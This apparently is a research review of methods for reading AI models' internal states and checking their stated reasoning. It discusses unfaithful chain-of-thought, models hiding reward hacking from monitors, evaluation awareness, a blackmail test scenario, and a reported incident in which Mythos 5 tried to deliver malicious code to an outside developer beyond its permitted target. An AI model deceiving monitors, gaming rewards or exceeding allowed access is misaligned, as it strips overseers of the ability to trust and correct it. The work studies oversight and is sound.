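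This conclusion is reasonable, but the timing alone is weak support for it. The verbalizer reads a single layer and can omit things, so the lack of earlier references to deception doesn't prove there was no plan. The graph is better evidence because it explains the answer without a plan to deceive. Suppressing the "ends in 91" feature and checking whether Opus then reported 492 would test this explanation more directly.

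Anthropic's two descriptions of the case also differ on what the readings contributed. The system card says the graph revealed the earlier answer, and it cites readings only for the tokens after that answer. The later paper says the readings suggested the explanation and the graph confirmed it. It is therefore uncertain whether the readings alone would have led investigators to the cause.

An operator can catch this fault without knowing whether it was intentional. A program could compare each tool's output with what the model reports and flag any mismatch. Readings may be more useful when there is no tool output to compare. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and studied the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some readings contained phrases such as "mock license records". But scores on this test varied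 too much between training runs for the researchers to use it to compare versions of the method.

### Testing a reading by editing it

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a reading. Opus 4.6, like Claude 3.5 Haiku before it, seemed to plan the rhyme "rabbit" at the line break of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the reading at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited readings through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results, $\Delta$, to steer the model:

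$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added list is half as long as the original activations. At this strength and above, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". But the edit produced the intended rhyme only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or have more effect at another layer.

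An edit containing the word "mouse" may simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A different edit, which changed "reward" to "penalty" in readings of a prompt about odd and even numbers, avoids this problem because neither word appears in the answer. It also changed the model's behaviour, as the next section describes. These results show that some of a reading's content corresponds to activity that affects the output, but not that the rest of the reading is true.

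### False details and reliable themes

Much of what the verbalizer writes is false. For a text about Korean historical records, one reading named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites figures for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details.

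Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read for themes and give more weight to claims that recur. When they compared the readings for the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more often true. This favours the Russian explanation, because the references to Russian continued throughout the conversation. Looking for recurring claims helps less when the model represents something at only one token.

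Removing a true claim from a reading usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, so further training should reduce false claims. In Anthropic's models, however, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. They also tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the preceding text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the readings. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the reading offered three different names, including "Tracy Ellzell".

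These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because a claim about the model's own processing could be true without any support in the text. The readings also contained a lot of real information, since another language model that saw only a reading picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

Some of this information must come from the activations and not just from the text the model was processing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with three versions of the same model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The readings differed between the versions even where the text was identical. A verbalizer that only reproduced the text would have given the same reading for all three.

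That test also supports using a verbalizer on a version of a model that it was not trained on. Anthropic did this when it built its tool from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and used it on later snapshots. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

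### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

The reconstructor can work from a description that identifies the activations without explaining them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a reading in which the activations respond to words like "sorry" because the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for an accurate reconstruction. The reading would then score just as well without the part about softening bad news, or with a false claim in its place that had a similar effect on the reconstructor.

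Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general version of this point. Let $r$ be any rule that rewrites every description into a different one and can be undone. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it first, then

$$\text{AR}\big(r^{-1}(r(z))\big) = \text{AR}(z)$$

The reconstruction error is exactly the same as before. For example, if $r$ swapped the words "Russian" and "Spanish" everywhere, the autoencoder would reconstruct the activations equally well, but an investigator reading its output would conclude that the model had represented the user as a Spanish speaker. So no reconstruction score can establish that the words have their ordinary meaning.

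The proof doesn't show that real autoencoders develop such codes. Starting from readable summaries makes them less likely, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in their models. Paraphrasing the readings or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, but the drop should have been larger if the information were hidden in a private use of words.

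Zhang and Turner's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B show that the starting summaries matter a lot. In one experiment, they added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a fixed sentence takes up space and carries no information about the activations. In another, they had Claude write deliberately false summaries.

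| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the text's final word correctly, and the paragraph about that word contributes most to the reconstruction. This was a small model with little training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made many more plausible claims but explained less of the variance (61%), so a higher reconstruction score doesn't mean truer readings in that comparison either.

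Denamganaï also tested whether readings help a person or program tell true accounts from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true account and then eight rivals with one or two details changed. Another model ranked these accounts using either a reading or the transcript. Denamganaï scored each source of evidence by

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

where $A$ is the chance of ranking the true account above a false one, and $A_0$ is the same chance when the evidence comes from the wrong conversation. If a reading raises this chance from 0.56 to 0.615, the gain is about 12%.

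The gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% from the transcript. The readings were much better for identifying which conversation an account described, as one would expect from training that rewards identification. Denamganaï's test was harder than Anthropic's practice of comparing readings across many tokens, because it used one reading per conversation, taken near the end. But some information was clearly lost when the activations were put into words. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the hint never appeared in the readings.

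Training can also fail to reward a description that is true and informative. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two. The remaining two still average to zero, so every reconstruction of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description. They therefore trained a reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single guess. This kept the readings informative and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

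### Models that answer questions about activations

Before natural language autoencoders, researchers had trained language models to answer specific questions about activations. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, uses activations from conversations in which a hidden instruction shapes the assistant's behaviour. Questions about that behaviour therefore have known answers, which the model learns to give from the activations alone. Activation oracles extend this approach by training on yes-or-no questions about texts and on predicting the words before or after the point the activations come from, as well as on the LatentQA questions. An investigator can then ask an oracle a question such as "What language is this text in?"

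Asking directly is convenient when the investigator knows what to look for, but in the Russian case nobody had reason to ask about the user's native language until it appeared in the readings. A question can also bias the answer. An oracle asked whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker might answer yes because the question makes it sound likely. The verbalizer had no such cue, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider an unprompted reading stronger evidence.

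The researchers found two more problems when they fine-tuned verbalizers into activation oracles. Rewording a question could change an oracle's score by about 10%, and the oracles confidently made up explanations. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, for example, one gave a reason involving memorable brand names. The researchers had used only one narrow set of questions, so better training might reduce both problems. The oracles did better when first trained as autoencoders, but training them to reproduce the words that preceded the activations was simpler, often worked about as well, and took less compute.

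Denamganaï also tried an activation oracle on Gemma, and the gain was 19%. This doesn't show which method is better, because the oracle received only a generic request to describe the text, and it read a layer it wasn't trained on.

### Using the readings in an investigation

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading a model's activations helps to predict how its behaviour will change when someone edits the prompt. They studied unexpected behaviour in ordinary prompts. For example, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effect of such edits from the transcript, with or without tools for reading the activations. Natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders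 did not improve its predictions.

The readings usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Similarly, in the Russian case, the readings showed a representation of Russian before "vodka", but it took replacing "vodka" with "champagne" to show that the reply didn't depend on the word. An operator who can run the model should therefore edit the prompt first, because this uses fewer resources and directly tests whether the output depends on the edited text.

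Training an autoencoder for longer doesn't reliably close such gaps. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning raised the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score on classifying texts only from 83% to 86%. Bazzani and Mossing found that every test score improved early in training, but some later fell even as reconstruction kept improving. For example, the readings became worse at revealing the method a model had used to solve a maths problem. A short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the readings more accurate, but applying this reward throughout training made them vague.

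The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over several tokens before describing them. Averaging made silent fabrications easier to find as long as the averaging window was no longer than the fabricated passage, but it hid a secret word that was prominent at only a few tokens.

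Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating readings as hypotheses and checking them by other means. They could check the readings for both faults, using a changed prompt and the training data for one and an attribution graph for the other. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best when investigators least need the readings. If a model conceals a goal or suspects it is being tested, there may be no training example or tool output to compare with the reading.

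## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than training the two extra models that a natural language autoencoder requires. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the attribution graph showed that Claude had used a different one.

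Claude had worked along two paths at once, a circuit that Ameisen and colleagues had also analysed:

- On the approximate path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- On the exact path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 activated a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer. The graph showed no step in which Claude carried a 1.

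The feature for the last digit was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, when Claude completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers that both end in 9, the year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that such features supply the last digit. The researchers also drew a graph for the conversation in which they asked Claude to explain itself, and found the same features behind "95", so Claude had not switched to the school method there.

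The mismatch arises because Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training strengthened whatever computation produced correct sums. Claude learned to explain its sums by imitating text in which people describe carrying the one, and training did not require these explanations to match the computation.

An explanation that comes after the answer can still be correct. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked Claude which other symptom to ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances, then explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before Claude wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, a symptom of the other likely diagnosis. Preeclampsia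 was therefore at least part of the real reason for Claude's first suggestion.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have helped to produce it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. But the model can also write steps that lead to an answer it got some other way. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer.

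Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. In the first, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did find the square root of 64. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. But the graph is incomplete, so Claude may have done a calculation the researchers couldn't see.

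In the third example, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5. Claude divided 4 by 5 internally, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and then multiplied by 5 to get the user's answer. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made Claude less likely to write 0.8.

The researchers then changed the number the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning always ended at the new number. In the square-root problem, Claude still got the right answer, though with some second-guessing. An operator without access to a model's activations can also run this test, by changing the user's suggestion and checking whether the reasoning changes to match.

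The graph did not show why Claude used the hint at all, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. The researchers also chose the examples with a clear idea of what they would find. They showed that a graph can expose false reasoning but did not measure how often reasoning is false.

### How often models admit to using a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones by planting hints in questions, without looking inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer to the one it pointed to, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned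 using the hint. On average, Claude's did in 25% of cases and R1's in 39%.

Some answers would have changed even without the clue, so the calculation has to allow for chance. Suppose each question has four options and the clue points to one the model didn't choose before. Out of 1,000 questions, 200 answers switch to the option in the clue and 40 switch to one of the other two. If chance switches are equally likely to land on any of the three options, about 20 of the 200 were accidental and 180 were due to the clue. If the reasoning mentions the clue in 45 of those 180 cases, the rate is 25%.

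Anthropic also trained a model on questions where it was rewarded for following a clue to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the clue almost every time, but in most versions of the test its written reasoning mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. An operator who relied on that reasoning would have missed nearly all of this behavior.

In a simpler test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number in a prompt that also said even numbers would earn a reward. Opus gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The reward had probably influenced its choice, because the edit from "reward" to "penalty" described in the previous section changed which answers Opus treated as rewarded.

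This was a toy problem, but Anthropic found a similar omission when it audited Claude Mythos Preview before release. Readings from training showed the model reasoning about how its work would be graded, although it hadn't written any of this down.

A model may leave an influence out of its stated reasons without trying to deceive, just as a person who follows a professor's advice may not think to mention it. Whether or not the omission is deceptive, a monitor that reads the reasoning misses the influence.

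### When a task requires written reasoning

A model could easily use the hints without writing anything. It computes each token in a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something. Copying an answer from a clue or adding two small numbers takes few steps. In a long calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If the chain of thought were false, the model would be working with the wrong numbers, so the text has to contain at least some of the real reasoning.

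METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a test of this idea by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro hard science questions in one subject, such as chemistry, and instructed them to make their reasoning look as if it were about another, such as biology. A separate model then checked the result for reasoning about the hidden subject. Neither Gemini model could avoid detection without help. Emmons and colleagues found more generally that a chain of thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

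The main argument for using written reasoning as a safeguard is that a dangerous plan with many steps should be harder to carry out without writing out the reasoning than a hint is to follow. The rates from hint experiments may therefore overstate how often a monitor would miss such a plan, although they are still reason to expect that it will miss some simple influences.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a further reason. Developers usually score only the final answer, so training shapes the reasoning only insofar as it affects that answer. The reasoning may then contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. An automated monitor can flag suspicious passages in the reasoning, even if the monitor is weaker than the model it checks. GPT-4o, for instance, could effectively monitor the stronger o3-mini for reward hacking, which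 means exploiting the scoring to earn a high score instead of doing the task.

The argument gets weaker as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve more problems this way than earlier models could. Reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was a less reliable way to tell what the model was doing than reading its predecessor's. An operator can't assume a monitor that worked on one model will work as well on the next.

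### How training can distort the reasoning

A developer who sees a model discussing a shortcut in its reasoning may want to penalise the discussion. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results.

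Over the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. A developer who counted those terms would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80.

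In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The quoted passage doesn't include how much hacking increased in the second run, so the penalty may not have caused the 26% rise. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

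Cheng adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro does especially well on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability that didn't exist when the model came out. If a model scores high, finding nothing suspicious in its reasoning is less reassuring, though the score doesn't show that the model hides anything.

Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect that reasoning. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn points for completing a task and lose points when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose success is worth 10 points, and an agent succeeds 40% of the time when following the rule and 90% when breaking it. The monitor catches 20% of violations and deducts 15 points each time. Following the rule then earns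 4 points on average, and breaking it earns 9 − 3 = 6.

Training will favour the violation, and it can also favour the reasoning that leads to it. A chain of thought that finds an excuse for ignoring the rule earns more points than one that applies the rule, even though nobody scores the excuse. If the monitor caught 40% of violations, breaking the rule in this example would earn only 3 points, and training would favour following it. But Baum warns that further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor.

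A model's excuses for its outputs can be well written. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research argues that garbled, jargon-filled reasoning can be a better sign than clear, principled prose. Garbled text suggests that training has put little pressure on how the reasoning looks. Schoen cites research in which models rationalised more, and fooled monitors more often, as their rewards moved further from their stated values. This is a reason to distrust polished reasoning, but garbled reasoning is harder for a monitor to read.

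### Reading silent reasoning in the J-space

If a model reasons without writing its reasoning down, investigators need another way to follow it. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a method for finding words that a model is ready to use but may never write. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

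A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, it gives the change in each number in the last layer for a small change in each number in an earlier layer $\ell$. The rates depend on the prompt, so the researchers averaged them over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of an earlier token $t$ and a token $t'$ at the same place or later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

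Here $h_\ell$ is the list of activations under study, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last layer into logits. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activations push the model to write it, now or later. Averaging separates a general readiness to use a word from the effect of one prompt.

Suppose the activations at an earlier layer are (1, 3), and that in the last layer the first number favours "orange" and the second favours "wall". An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly and would rank "wall" first. If the layers in between swap the two numbers on average, the J-lens converts the activations to (3, 1) before applying $W_U$, and ranks "orange" first.

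The researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers. When they told Sonnet to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. A monitor that read only the text would have missed the arithmetic. Sonnet was less able to suppress a subject, and telling it to ignore one produced more traces of that subject than not mentioning it.

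The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these word patterns can describe. It accounts for at most a tenth of the activations' variance. When they suppressed it, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex silent reasoning.

This makes the J-space useful for checking whether a model has left something out. In safety tests, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared there when the output contained nothing of the kind. The next section covers models that suspect they are being tested but don't say so. But a word's absence from the J-space is only weak evidence that the model isn't reasoning about something, because the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

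Developers can also use the J-space to change a model's silent reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in conversations without interruptions, although the training had not included the better behaviour itself. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space after the training, and removing them largely undid the improvement. This suggests that the representations a model uses to explain itself can also guide what it does.

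### Testing whether a model can report its own state

A language model introspects when it reports something about its internal state that it could not have worked out from the text alone. Researchers can test this by putting a concept into the model's activations and checking whether the model reports it.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before Sonnet answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" activity with the "Rugby" activity and changed nothing else, Sonnet answered "Rugby".

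They then split the activations for each concept into the part inside the J-space, which usually held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, and swapping the rest did so in 5%. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the 5% fell to zero. The swaps are strong evidence that reports of this kind depend on the J-space.

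In a harder test, the researchers told Sonnet that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They planted the concept "lightning" while Sonnet was processing the question. Sonnet named lightning when it had to identify the thought but not earlier in its answer, so the change had not simply made it write the word everywhere. Across many concepts, Sonnet named the planted one in most trials.

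However, the researchers had written the opening of Sonnet's answer, in which it claimed to have noticed a thought. When they planted nothing, Sonnet was most likely to name an elephant. Even that answer was not arbitrary, since the lens had already shown the word "elephant" while Sonnet was processing the question. The test therefore shows that the content of a report can depend on the model's internal state, but not that the model can tell whether anyone has planted a thought.

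In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who study consciousness, see close similarities between the J-space and the brain's "global workspace", a proposed system that makes information available for speech and reasoning. They also discuss the differences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. The practical question for judging a model's explanations is which of its computations it can report.

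Many of them seem to stay outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a passage that called for an adjective and asked for the next word, it answered "unacceptable". It had evidently used the grammar of the passage, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked for the next word's part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared while Sonnet was processing the same passage, and Sonnet answered correctly.

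A similar separation could explain Claude's answer about how it added 36 and 59. Claude may have been able to use the features that added the numbers but not report them, so it gave the schoolbook explanation instead. Nobody has tested this for the sum. Researchers could test it directly by looking for the two paths in the J-space, then putting one of them there and checking whether Claude's explanation changes.

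## Whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test

A safety test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model would act the same way when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use.

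An operator learns less from a test that an unsafe model can recognise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would misbehave in use. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one that doesn't recognise the test passes 30% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to 7%. If an unsafe model recognises the test half the time, and then passes as often as a safe one, a pass lowers the chance only to 14%. If it always recognises the test, a pass leaves the chance at 20%.

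Some models write in their output that they may be being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model wrote this too often for the results to be reliable. But a model can also recognise a test without writing so, and detecting this requires looking at its activations.

### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

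Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model behaved well only because it recognised tests. The model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare how the model, at different stages of training, processed scenarios meant to provoke misconduct. The features that had grown most included some for fake or suspicious content. Suppressing representations of this kind during the tests made misconduct more frequent in some cases. Suppressing randomly chosen features had less effect, so the increase did not come merely from disturbing the model.

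This is evidence that some of Sonnet's good behaviour depended on those representations, but it doesn't show that Sonnet would misbehave that often in use. A feature for suspicious content may help a model detect dishonest requests as well as artificial ones, so suppressing it could weaken both abilities. Suppressing random features doesn't control for that. A stricter control would suppress features for related ideas, such as fiction or manipulation by a user. The intervention also puts the model in a state that real users' requests don't produce, in which it processes an obviously staged scenario but has trouble representing it as staged.

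*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along a direction that separates tests from real use changed the model's behaviour on three unrelated tasks, and random directions of matching size reproduced none of the effects. The steering also modestly reduced accuracy on general tasks. Across the open models in the paper, most measures of evaluation awareness did not correlate significantly with each other. A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a model would score low on another.

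### The blackmail scenario

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer. In a simulated job, the model learns that the engineer, Kyle, is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. But a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in English, produced "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

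Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common such readings were across seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the reading at each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 readings referred to a test. The grader had to separate these from readings that only described a task's format, such as "Indian chemistry exam format". Two of the researchers graded 186 readings by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

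That agreement would not be enough by itself, because each transcript has 50 readings, and any one of them could raise a false alarm. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of readings, it would flag 78% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The results from real traffic are more reassuring, since the method flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rates were also low in ordinary user traffic.

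The researchers treated 4% as a rough level of background noise. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus's outputs never mentioned any suspicion of being tested. The cut-off is uncertain, though, because 4% represents two cases in 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. An evaluation only slightly above 5% may not differ from real use.

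Opus voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test, and there the readings showed less awareness than the written text did. Sampling explains part of this gap. If a model refers to a test in 20 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of those 20 only about 22% of the time. But the readings also missed the suspicion at tokens right next to where Opus had written it, which sampling more tokens wouldn't fix.

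### Testing a belief that nobody can observe

Researchers cannot directly check whether Opus believed it was in a test, but they can change something that should strengthen or weaken that belief and see whether the measurement moves the same way. Doctors check a pain scale similarly, by seeing whether scores fall after a painkiller. Comparing evaluations with real traffic was one such check, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues carried out two more.

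Researchers steered Opus with the difference between its activations on two matched prompts, only one of which stated that it was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards the statement raised measured awareness of being tested and steering away lowered it. This held even for multiple-choice exams on which Opus never mentioned a test. An earlier audit of nine alignment evaluations found almost no such awareness on six of them before any steering. On the other three, both silent and voiced awareness fell steadily as the researchers steered harder against it.

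They also had Claude rewrite the user's prompts in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was the same or lower on every rewritten evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The results fit the claim that the readings track a belief, but Opus may only represent that a text looks like a benchmark, without concluding that anyone is testing it, much as a person can recognise the style of an exam question in a newspaper quiz. Real traffic and realistic prompts contain less of that style, so measured awareness would fall in both comparisons either way. Steering avoids this problem, but it adds activity related to testing, and a verbalizer that only described the added activity would report more awareness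 whether or not the model's belief had changed. It would help to know whether Opus also acted differently when the readings changed, in ways that only a belief about being tested would explain.

Even if the readings track the belief, their scale is arbitrary. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that Opus thinks it is in a test a fifth of the time, because checking 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions.

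An easier method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. But the question may prompt it to connect clues that it had not connected while working, and a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

### The disagreement over Anthropic's newer models

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an incident covered in the next section. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's conduct. Anthropic's is titled *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved this way much less. Anthropic suggested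 that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

AISI's evidence comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. The researchers gave each model a hacking exercise with a permitted target and recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. They also read the models' reasoning to see why a model held back when it did.

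| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
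| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. Anthropic's later models did both much more often. In a simulated repeat of the July incident, Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected a test.

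These results also give some support to Anthropic's position, because the later Claude models mostly gave scope or harm as their reason for stopping, as better training should lead them to do. This support is limited because a model that recognises a test might give the same reasons.

The size of the drop, from 60% to 0.3%, is a stronger argument. Suppose Mythos 5.1 were just as ready to attack as Mythos 5 and held back only when it recognised the test. It would then have to recognise the test in 99.5% of the runs in which it would otherwise have attacked. Silent recognition could be that common, but it seems more likely that something else improved too.

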